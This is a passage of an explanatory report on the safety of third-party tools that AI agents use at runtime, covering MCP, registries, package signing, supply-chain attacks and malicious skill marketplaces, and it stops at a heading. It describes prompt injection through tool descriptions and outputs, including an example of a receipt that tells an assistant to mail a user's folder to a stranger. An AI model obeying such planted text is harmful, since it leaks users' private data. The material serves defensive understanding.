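# Who vouches for safety when AI agents assemble third-party tools at runtime

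## How agents find and use other people's tools while they run

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any outside function that the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching a database or sending mail. Agents commonly use tools that somebody else wrote, and by 2026 some agents could also look for new ones during a task. Nobody may have tested the resulting combination of agent and tools. Who can vouch for its safety, and for which part of it, depends on how it was assembled.

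Tools usually reach an agent through a tool server, a program that runs on the user's machine or a remote one and offers one or more tools. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in a particular form. The host is the application that runs the agent, connects it to tools and passes on its calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Hosts and agents find tools in catalogues called registries. Engineers often call the software around the model a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found support for skills in nine.

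Suppose a person asks an assistant to sort a year of household paperwork. The assistant finds one tool that turns photographs of receipts into text, another that summarises letters and bills, and a third that can mail the result to whoever needs it. One letter raises a tax question, which the assistant passes to an agent run by another company. The job now involves four outside suppliers. None of them knew which other tools or agents the assistant would use, and the person who asked may not know either.

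### The Model Context Protocol

A host and a tool server usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. About a year later it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026).

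The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. In older versions, a host and a server opened a session with a handshake, and both stored the session's state. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version, the calling application's identity and the features it supports. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project made two other changes relevant to oversight. Requests to remote servers now include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the message body. The list of tools a server returns also has a time limit, and a host can keep using its stored copy until that limit passes. At the release, the project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

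According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves each application to decide how it uses the model and manages what the model reads. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) points out that MCP specifies no step at which a person must approve a call. MCP also does not define how an agent learns that a server exists. Every deployment therefore depends on addresses that somebody entered beforehand, a manually maintained registry or one vendor's own discovery method, according to an Internet Engineering Task Force draft.

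A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers how one agent hands work, such as the tax question, to another. Under A2A, an agent describes itself to other agents in a file called an agent card.

### From request to tool call

Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, installed four hosts and logged what passed between host and model. Applied to the first receipt in the pile, the sequence they describe runs as follows:

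1. The host connects to each configured tool server and asks what it offers. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters that the tool needs. The host merges these into one list.
2. The user types the request. The host sends it to the model together with the tool list, the conversation so far and the host's own standing instructions. All this text forms the model's context, meaning everything the model can take into account when it writes an answer.
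3. The model compares the request with the descriptions. It writes back the name of one tool and values for its parameters, in this case the receipt reader and the name of an image file. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The host turns that answer into a call and sends it to the tool server. By default the hosts that Li and Gao examined asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered a mode that skips the question.
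5. The server runs its code and returns the text of the receipt. The host adds this text to the context, and the model reads it and chooses the next step.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) formally defines a tool as four elements, t = ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩, where the schema lists the parameters and the implementation is the code. It defines selection as a function f(q, M), which takes the user's query q and the visible metadata M of the available tools and returns one tool or none. The code is not an input, so the model picks a tool based on what its publisher wrote about it, and a false description can look exactly like an accurate one.

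### Prompt injection

The model's context contains the user's request alongside tool descriptions written by strangers and the results from their tools. All of it is text, and models cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Prompt injection is text in a tool's description or output that the model treats as an instruction. For example, somebody could print an instruction at the foot of a receipt for any AI assistant to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The receipt reader would transcribe it correctly, and if the model followed it, the mail tool would send the email, with both tools working as described.

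A hostile publisher can also write the instruction into the description. Li and Gao found that hosts stored descriptions without validating them and then ran whatever call the model returned. A hostile description could make the model perform extra operations, such as extracting private data, or change how the model used harmless tools from other servers in the same host. In the household case, the summariser would not have to run, because its description enters the context along with all the others.

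How much damage an injection can do depends on which tools the agent can use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by sending mail or making a payment. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads of a smaller set of servers and could not see whether anybody called the tools afterwards, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

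### What differs from ordinary software

The developer of an ordinary application chooses its libraries, writes the calls to them into the code and tests the whole program before release. Reviewers can find each call to a library. Scanners can check the list of libraries against databases of known flaws, and the developer can remove a bad library before any of its code runs.

Majeed and colleagues studied tool servers as dependencies of the same sort but found that they are used differently. The model decides during the job which tool to call and when, so there is no fixed set of calls to review. The practices around tool servers are also weaker. Applications that list their servers in a configuration file have no standard name for it (the most common, mcp.json, appears in 30.7% of them), which makes automatic auditing hard, and tool servers have no vulnerability database of their own.

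The number of possible combinations also makes it hard to test tools together in advance. Claude's directory listed over 950 tool servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). There are about 142 million different sets of three among 950 servers, even without counting the order of the calls or the many tools one server can offer. A developer can test the sets that seem likely, but these might well not include the household assistant's set of three.

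### Installed, approved or discovered

Agents differ greatly in how widely they may look for tools. In the most restricted arrangement, the user or an administrator installs tools in advance and the model chooses only among those. Somebody could, in principle, test the whole set, but keeping track of it is hard. Installing a skill usually means copying it into a folder that belongs to one agent, and *@skills* (2026) counted 54 different project folders for the same format across 75 agents. A server may also change its tools after installation. *Dynamic Tool Discovery for MCP Plugins* (Levert, 2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a server's current tools at runtime, where the installed package used to carry a fixed list. In that case, the administrator approves a connection to a set of tools that can change.

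Large organisations often have more tools than a model can handle well at once. Fifty tool definitions can fill 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Anthropic warns that models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. Its tool search, on by default with some exceptions, keeps definitions out of the context until the agent searches for them. The agent then chooses at runtime from a list that somebody approved beforehand. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) reported that Uber has built a gateway for this purpose over more than 800 internal servers and 5,000 tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that shows the model only two tools, one to search and one to execute. This gateway works with six clients, including ChatGPT and Claude Code.

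GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced a "Registry only" policy, under which the host enforces a company's approved list by blocking any server that is not in the company's own registry. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) added an agent finder, which searches either a private registry or GitHub's curated public catalogue. It returns ranked suggestions, and the user decides whether to install them.

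In open discovery, an agent searches for tools from publishers that nobody on the user's side has reviewed. The most prominent design is Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a specification that Google, Microsoft, GitHub and other companies announced in June 2026. A publisher puts a catalogue file on its own web domain, and search services index the file. An agent describes its task to one of these services and receives a set of matches, with instructions for connecting to each. In Google's demonstration, a client finds and runs new tools entirely at runtime. ARD can also serve a closed company catalogue, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* states that ARD does not replace an organisation's own decisions about trust. *Skilldex* (2026), a package manager for skills, similarly lets an agent search for and install them mid-session without the user having to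 use a terminal.

The same range exists for whole agents. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a July draft, distinguishes between contacting a known partner, searching within a consortium of organisations that trust one another, and searching freely across the internet. The household's tax question could go to the family accountant's agent or to whichever agent came first in a search, and the user would have very different reasons to trust the answer in each case.

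No published survey appears to count these cases separately. The nearest evidence is from Majeed and colleagues, who classified 1,723 open-source host applications on GitHub in 2026. Of these, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. Users can switch servers or tools on and off beforehand in 77.2%, but only 37.2% stop for approval before a tool runs, and 20.0% have neither control. Installing tools in advance looks like the norm, at least in open-source hosts. The researchers examined code without observing the applications running, and they left out commercial products. The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* describes how AI clients now learn of available tools as "mostly manual".

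There is less data on companies. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 senior technical leaders at large firms in December 2025, and 41% had MCP servers in limited or broad production. Stacklok sells a platform for such servers, and its survey did not cover how agents chose among them. Jeremiah Lowin, who created the MCP toolkit FastMCP, told The Pragmatic Engineer that internal servers see far more use than public ones. That would fit the use of company lists, but administrators could just as well have installed those internal servers by hand. Open discovery appears so far in specifications, demonstrations and early products, none of which came with usage figures.

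### The parties to a call

Six parties can have a hand in a single tool call, even one as small as reading a receipt.

| Party | What it controls | In the household example |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The tool's code and description | Whoever released the receipt reader, the summariser or the mail tool |
| Registry operator | Which tools appear in the catalogue | The company or project behind the catalogue that the assistant searched |
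| Host maker | What the model sees, when the user must approve, and the call itself | The maker of the assistant application |
| Model developer | The training of the model that reads descriptions and picks tools | The AI company whose model the application uses |
| Deployer | The agent's task, permissions and authority | The firm that offers the assistant as a service (in an office, the employer) |
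| User | The request, and sometimes the approval of a call | The person with the paperwork |

One company can hold several of these positions. Anthropic develops the Claude models, makes hosts for them and runs a directory of tool servers. A publisher, by contrast, may be one person with a coding agent. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new tool servers from February 2026. Registry operators differ in what they check, and the official registry of the Model Context Protocol project holds information that publishers report about themselves. The tax agent adds a second set of parties, most of whom the user can't see.

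### The five claims

A party that vouches for a tool makes at least one of five claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. Origin: the tool comes from the publisher whose name it carries. Proof of origin does not show that the copy on the user's machine is still the one that the publisher released.
2. Integrity: nobody has altered the tool since its release. An unaltered tool can still do harm if the publisher built the harm in, or made a mistake.
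3. Behaviour alone: the tool does what its description promises, and nothing further, when a tester runs it by itself. The receipt reader and the mail tool can both pass such a test and still, inside one agent, form a route from private papers to a stranger's inbox.
4. Behaviour in combination: a particular set of tools stays within stated limits when one agent uses them together. A test of the set covers the versions, the model and the settings of that day.
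5. Continued validity: the earlier findings still hold when the agent makes the call. For a remote tool server this is hard to establish from outside, since its operator can replace the code between two calls without sending the user anything new to inspect.

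## Proving who published a tool

Package registries host packages, which are bundles of code that other software can install. The best-known registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and publishers release many tool servers through them. Registries were trying to establish origin and integrity, the first two claims, long before agents began calling tools. They and their users rely on five main methods.

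| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace check | The publisher controlled a particular account or domain | Whether that is the company the user has in mind |
| Hash and pinned version | This copy is identical to one that somebody chose earlier | Who made it, and whether it was safe to begin with |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whose key it is, and whether a thief used it |
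| Trusted publishing | A particular build workflow uploaded the release (only the registry can check this) | Whether an attacker had got into the workflow |
| Signed provenance | A particular workflow built the release from a particular repository (anyone can check this) | Whether the source or the workflow was sound |

### How the MCP Registry checks a name

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, stores only metadata: a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The code stays on npm, PyPI or another host, and the Registry leaves security scanning to others. Each name begins with a namespace that corresponds to a GitHub account or a web domain. Only the GitHub user alice can publish io.github.alice/weather-server, for example, and publishing under com.example requires control of example.com. The MCP Registry accepts three kinds of proof:

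- GitHub login. The publisher logs in through GitHub and receives the namespace of that account. Only an Owner of an organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, which would have let any member overwrite the organisation's servers.
- DNS record. The publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the domain's DNS settings. At login, the publisher's software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the Registry checks that signature against the public key.
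- File on the website. This works like the DNS method, except that the public key sits in a file at a fixed address on the domain.

The MCP Registry also has to connect the server's name to code. An npm package must contain the name in a field called mcpName, and the Registry looks for a similar line in the README of a PyPI package. Only somebody with publishing rights can add that text, so a match shows that the package's publisher agreed to the listing. For remote servers, the Registry verifies that the publisher controls the namespace, but not that they control the web address where the server runs.

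A verified name can still mislead. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* points out that publishers can register look-alike names. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes how an attacker can claim a GitHub account name that its owner has deleted or changed, then recreate servers that registries still list. Domains can also change hands when they lapse, and PyPI (2025) now checks periodically for expired ones. Someone who steals an organisation's token for the MCP Registry can overwrite any server in that organisation's namespace.

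### A check that failed open

Until version 1.7.9, the Registry sometimes skipped its ownership check for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It normally checked ownership by fetching the image from an outside service such as Docker Hub and looking for a label containing the server's name. If the service returned a "too many requests" error, the Registry accepted the listing without checking the label. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes this as failing open. For every other package type, the Registry rejected the listing after this kind of error.

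An attacker could cause the overload on purpose. Docker Hub allowed the Registry 100 lookups every six hours, while the Registry accepted about three submissions a second from one address. GCVE's *GHSA-2v5f-5r6w-p67r* calculates that one person could use up the allowance in roughly 33 seconds and then list somebody else's image under their own name. The Registry also skipped the check without an attack, because Docker Hub routinely rejects requests at busy times. The damage was limited because an attacker could not alter the image itself, and the database entry rates the effect on integrity as low, but the Registry gave no sign that it had skipped the check.

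### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A host that pins a tool records its exact version and hash and refuses anything else, so a malicious new release does not reach it automatically. Many installations lack this protection. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, users downloaded the bad versions 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them. About 40–50% of installs had no pinned version, according to Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*. Pinning doesn't help if the first copy was already bad, and it can't cover a remote server's code, because the host never receives that code.

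A signature ties a file to a key. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but users still need to know whose key it is. npm signs every release with its own key, which shows that the release came through npm but not who uploaded it. PyPI dropped PGP, an older signature system, and introduced signed attestations (PyPI, 2024) instead.

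Publishers have often uploaded releases with a token, a long-lived password that software uses and a thief can copy. Trusted publishing replaces the token with a short-lived credential. The project registers a build workflow, an automated script that runs on a service such as GitHub Actions, and the workflow obtains a credential for each upload. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI cannot share this credential with anybody else, so users have to trust PyPI about who published a release.

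Signed provenance makes similar information public. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, gives the workflow a short-lived certificate that identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The workflow's build service uses the certificate to sign an attestation, a statement of how the package was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades such builds. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the provenance record. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing keys out of their reach. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA (2026). Level 2 is enough to expose some impostors, because someone who registers a fake package cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository.

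### Shai-Hulud and the attacks of 2026

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal developers' credentials and use them to publish infected versions of more packages. Larson dates the first to September 2025, the second to November 2025 and a third, Mini Shai-Hulud, to April and May 2026. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs several attacks from autumn 2025, including those on the packages @ctrl/tinycolor and posthog-node. Neither package had published provenance before, so its absence from the malicious versions could not alert anyone. RedMonk reported that after the first worm, GitHub, which owns npm, announced plans for shorter-lived tokens, stronger login checks and wider use of trusted publishing.

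On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's compromised npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests. Earlier axios releases had come through a trusted publisher and these two had not, so anyone who compared them could have noticed. But the attacker controlled the account and could have registered a new trusted publisher. The LiteLLM attack, which PyPI wrote up two days later, could not be noticed this way because the project had no earlier attestations to compare against. SafeDep reported that a later LiteLLM release, 1.107.0, installed a credential stealer and a backdoor that were not in the project's public source code.

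The most important case for signing came on 11 May 2026, when attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web development libraries. Within 48 hours their worm had reached 172 packages and 403 versions across npm and PyPI, according to VentureBeat. One victim, the software company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customer systems.

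The TanStack attackers did not need to steal a password or forge a signature. SLSA describes three steps:

1. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. The attacker submitted a change containing malicious code.
2. That code altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow would later load.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read its identity token from memory and published directly to npm.

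Each malicious package therefore had a valid attestation that named the right repository and workflow, so checking for those would not have helped. VentureBeat described these as Level 3 attestations, but SLSA disputes this, since a Level 3 service would have prevented one build from tampering with another's cache. One anomaly outside the attestations was that packages had appeared on npm even though both release runs had failed. An alert for that combination could have caught the attack within minutes.

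### How much software carries proof

Adoption figures vary with what researchers counted. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) looked at the latest release of every package in four registries, including npm and PyPI. Many of these packages are dormant, and only 2.0–6.6% had attestations, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro sampled npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and found signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random selection. On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 had an attestation, and more than 20% used trusted publishing.

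There is less evidence on tool servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed all 21,643 servers in the MCP Registry in August 2026 and describes signing and provenance as largely absent, but did not measure how many servers had them. *MCP Ecosystem Security Pulse* (2026) scanned 316 packages and found that most came from individual npm accounts without provenance or trusted publishing. A study by the company Island, reported by SecurityBrief, found that 84% of MCP packages with a known number of maintainers or publishers listed only one. An attacker may need only one stolen login to publish a malicious version of such a package.

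Low adoption also makes missing proof less informative. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has offered a setting that blocks a release if its proof is weaker than an earlier release's. This check needs earlier proof to compare against, but only 17.5% of the 1,654 compromised npm packages that Santos-Grueiro examined had any. The true share is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns dominate the count.

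### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names the models tend to invent, register one and wait for somebody to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can register a name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Hosts often start a tool server with a command that downloads a package by name, so an agent that writes such a command from memory could invent a name and install an attacker's package.

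In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers were invented, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so registering one of them could expose users of several companies' products. Attackers do not seem to be registering invented names quickly. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up, which might make fewer mistakes.

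Smaller models invent package names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of its package names across four programming languages. The rate also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine and found invented names in 0–10% of cases on routine tasks, but in 40–73% on prompts they had designed to elicit them.

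Raj and Sahu propose checking whether a name exists on PyPI. This catches unregistered names early, but installing them would fail anyway. The dangerous names are those an attacker has registered, and these pass the check, so Raj and Sahu add a classifier that looks at the name and the package's metadata. Signatures are little help here because the attacker really is the package's publisher and can sign it, build it in a public workflow and attach valid provenance.

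### Does signing solve the problem?

Signatures identify a source without showing that it is safe. A publisher can sign malware deliberately, and *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that a signature covers a hidden routine or a compromised dependency just as it covers the rest of the code. Honest publishers can also lose control of their accounts or workflows, as happened at axios and TanStack. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. In a reconstruction of 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents, pnpm's setting would have flagged 17 for missing proof, but the attackers had enough access to add that proof to 15 of them.

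Supporters can reply that knowing the source is useful even if it does not prevent the first infection. Martin-Jones describes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* how responders used attestations to audit an attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, during and after the incident. Two of the malicious versions had come through the project's own workflow. Two later ones were uploaded with an old token that nobody had revoked and had no attestations, so responders could tell that they had two separate security holes to close. A record that names the repository and workflow also shows them where to look for other affected packages.

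Accountability is weaker when somebody has hijacked the publisher, because the evidence then points to a victim, or when the name belongs to an anonymous account. But stricter publishing rules stop some attacks outright. npm lets a project refuse all uploads that use a token, and Santos-Grueiro estimates that this would have blocked 20 of the 41 malicious releases. The other 21 came from accounts that the attackers had taken over completely. npm also lets maintainers hold a release until somebody approves it with a second factor, and since September 2026 they can approve it only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Signing is worth requiring, but a host still needs other evidence before it gives a signed tool access to anything valuable.

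### What a host should require

For any tool that runs locally, a host should record the exact version and hash, and confirm that the registry entry and the package refer to each other. If the package has provenance, the host should check it for the expected repository and workflow, because an attacker can obtain a valid attestation from their own repository. The host should usually ignore the tag, which changes with each release. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full identity, including branch and tag, would raise an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, compared with 13.9% if branch and tag were left out. For a remote server, the host should check that the address belongs to the domain in the server's name, because the MCP Registry does not check this. When an agent proposes a package from memory, the host should install it only if the name is on an approved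 list.

Agents should also wait at least a day before installing new versions. The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41. That estimate covers stolen accounts and tokens, not hijacked workflows like TanStack's. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it only works if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime.

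If proof is missing, the right response depends on the reason. If a service needed for the check is down or overloaded, the host should refuse the tool and try again later. If a publisher has supplied provenance before and a new release lacks it, the host should keep the old version and ask a person to investigate. Some of these investigations will be false alarms. pnpm's setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. If the alarm is false, the reviewer should approve that exact version, not the whole package. Exempting all of axios, for example, would have let in the attacker's release along with a genuine one that lacked provenance.

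Most publishers of tool servers have probably never supplied provenance, and a host that refused them all would have few tools left. The host can instead treat their origin as unproven and keep their tools away from private data until somebody has inspected them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that servers publish a signed document about themselves at a fixed web address. For the many servers that don't, the host would rely on a locally signed manifest, which makes somebody on the user's side responsible for admitting the tool.

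## Inspecting a tool before it is listed

Proof of origin shows who released a tool but not what the tool does. Somebody has to inspect the tool to find that out. A registry could do this once, before listing the tool, and spare every host and deployer the work. The inspection would support the claim about the tool's behaviour alone.

Inspectors look for vulnerable tools, which contain mistakes an attacker could exploit, and malicious tools, which their publishers intended to do harm. A missing check, for example, could let a stranger read files outside a vulnerable tool's own folder. Vulnerable tools seem to be far more common, and the publisher can usually fix them. The registry should remove a malicious tool and inspect everything else from the same publisher. Published figures often count vulnerable and malicious tools together, which can make a registry with a lot of careless code appear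 to have a lot of malicious publishers.

### What registries and directories check

The official MCP Registry verifies namespaces but does not scan code. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They leave servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities in place and advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", according to the registry's moderation policy. A receipt reader with a well-known security flaw could therefore stay listed.

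The MCP Registry's maintainers say their capacity is limited and rely on other registries for closer checks, including npm, PyPI and Docker, which hold the code, and catalogues such as GitHub's MCP registry, which pass entries from the official registry on to users. But npm and PyPI do not review first uploads either, so a new server can reach the MCP Registry before anybody has examined its code. When the maintainers mark a bad server as "deleted", its entry normally stays readable through the Registry's API, and each catalogue that copied the entry decides whether to drop it. The maintainers are considering AI-based spam detection, which would not address vulnerable code.

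Anthropic reviews tool servers, skills and plugins before it lists them in Claude's directories, and keeps reviewing them afterwards. Under the directory policy, a tool's description must precisely match what the tool does. Developers may not include hidden or encoded instructions, have Claude fetch instructions from elsewhere, or collect more of the user's data than the tool needs. They must supply a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. They must also confirm that they control every web address the software connects to. The MCP Registry does not check this for remote servers.

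Anthropic excludes some tools regardless of their quality. A developer needs its written permission to list software that moves money or carries out financial transactions, so the household assistant could find a listed tool to summarise a tax bill but probably not one to pay it. The policy does not describe the tests that reviewers run, so an outsider cannot tell whether they read a server's source code or only try its tools. For a remote server, they might have no code to read.

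*Registry criteria*, published by the vendor Stacklok, describes how the company scores projects for its own registry. Automated checks cover some attributes, and people judge others, such as the quality of the documentation. A project loses many points if it lacks a required attribute and fewer if it lacks an expected one. The registry separates "Verified" servers from experimental and community ones. Its thresholds include the number of maintainers and the number of GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks of a project.

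ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs skills from third parties. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClawHub inspects each skill. Three scanners examine the skill, then a language model combines their results with information about the skill's publisher and history and rates it clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also produces a skill card that documents the result. Having ClawHub sign the skill as a further step was still a proposal when the paper was written.

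| Catalogue | Main check before listing | Vulnerable tools | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of the namespace | Stay listed | What the code does |
| Anthropic's directories | Review against published rules | Developers must address problems to stay listed | How reviewers test for flaws |
| Stacklok's registry | Automated scoring and manual review | Affect the score, if the checks find them | Whether popularity reflects security |
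| ClawHub | Three scanners and an automated verdict | May receive a "suspicious" rating | What the skill does when an agent runs it |

### What app stores control

Apple and Google have inspected software from outside developers since the early days of the smartphone. Both require developers to register, and they combine automated checks with human review. If an app proves harmful after release, they can remove it and close the developer's account. Anthropic's directory policy is similar, but app stores have other controls that most tool registries lack.

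The most important safeguard is the operating system. A phone keeps each app's files separate and asks the user before an app can read contacts or use the camera, so a harmful app that gets through review starts with limited access. Google can also scan apps already on a phone and disable harmful ones. Apple and Google both process payments for digital goods, so they have records of the money and can withhold it from a fraudulent developer. In most countries, iPhone users have little choice but to install apps through Apple's store, so a developer who loses an account there loses most of the market.

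A tool registry usually controls only its own catalogue. Churchill (2026) points out in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that skills and local tool servers run with the agent's permissions on the user's machine. If one registry bans a publisher, the publisher can list the tool in another or distribute it directly. A host maker with its own directory has more control. Anthropic, for example, could in principle use a reviewer's findings to decide what the tool may do.

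The store for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, may be a closer comparison than a phone's app store, because an Alexa skill's code typically runs on a server that the developer controls. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the code on their servers after Amazon had approved the skill. The developer of a remote tool server can do the same after the tool is listed, and an inspection before listing cannot prevent it.

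Stores can also be slow to act on earlier findings. Research on browser marketplaces, also cited by Koc and colleagues, found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and that they stayed available after they were discovered. On PyPI, users could still get malicious packages from mirrors (copies of the registry) after researchers had found them. A tool registry could at least compare each new submission with the ones it has removed, and notify the catalogues that copy its listings of any removals.

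### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Malicious skills got onto ClawHub when the marketplace grew faster than its review. In an early audit, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and it later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace expanded. The malicious skills included programs that steal passwords and others that give an attacker remote control of the computer.

A single publisher could account for a large share of malicious skills. By February 2026, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had analysed 314 skills from one ClawHub account and identified all of them as malicious. They were disguised as ordinary tools, such as finance trackers and social media analysers. A reviewer who judged each skill separately would have repeated nearly the same work hundreds of times, while an investigation of the account could have dealt with all of them.

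After researchers published these early findings, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan, and began to block downloads of skills rated malicious. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that were not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts that published them after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of this size, but one team's findings are weak evidence of how many others remained.

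Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of ClawHub on 31 May 2026, when the automated review had rated 41,743 of 67,453 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. "Suspicious" means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it, often because it has broad permissions or does not fully disclose what it does. One skill with this label was a genuine remote control for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. Even a skill that would not harm the person who installs it can be rated "malicious", such as one that openly promotes ways to get around websites' bot detection.

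Several of the researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and others work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. The researchers present the labels as automated judgements, not as confirmed facts or as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

Fake copies of popular skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have installed a password stealer on Windows machines since July 2026. One copy had passed three security scans and was still listed on the marketplace skills.sh when Zahn reported on the campaign in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

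### Counting vulnerable and malicious tools separately

Most of the larger counts come from companies that sell security products. These companies have good access to malware samples but also a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. At least two of them report milder problems separately from malicious skills. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found a critical security issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) covers a larger analysis by the antivirus company ESET, which rated about 25,000 of roughly 900,000 skills suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

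TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* gives the most detailed breakdown of security issues in tool servers. TrendAI, which sells security products, matched 9,695 servers from public directories with the results of an earlier automated search for flaws. It found 5,832 servers with security issues, but for 3,573 of them the only issue was a lack of authentication, meaning they did not check who was calling them. TrendAI excluded those, leaving 2,259 servers with 4,982 issues.

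Of the 4,982 issues, 2,642 were vulnerabilities that developers had introduced by accident, and 2,155 were risky design choices. TrendAI classed the other 185, all prompt injections, as malicious behaviour. Its definition covers any behaviour that could harm an agent, regardless of intent, so the 185 issues are not a count of hostile publishers.

| Who counted | What they examined | Vulnerable or suspicious | Malicious |
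|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | 25,504 skills (37.8%) | 206 skills (0.3%) |
| ESET, via Expert Insights | About 900,000 skills | About 25,000 skills (2.8%) | Over 3,000 skills (0.3%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 13.4% with a critical issue | 76 payloads |
| TrendAI | 9,695 tool servers | 2,259 servers (23.3%) with any counted issue | 185 issues, intent not established |

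The share of suspicious skills ranges from 2.8% to 37.8%, which probably reflects different definitions more than different skills. The malicious shares in the two largest collections are much closer, at about one skill in 300. These counts cannot be added together, because several companies may have found the same skill. The same applies to a newer figure from the security company Acronis, which *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported without the total needed to compare rates.

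### How reliable the scanners are

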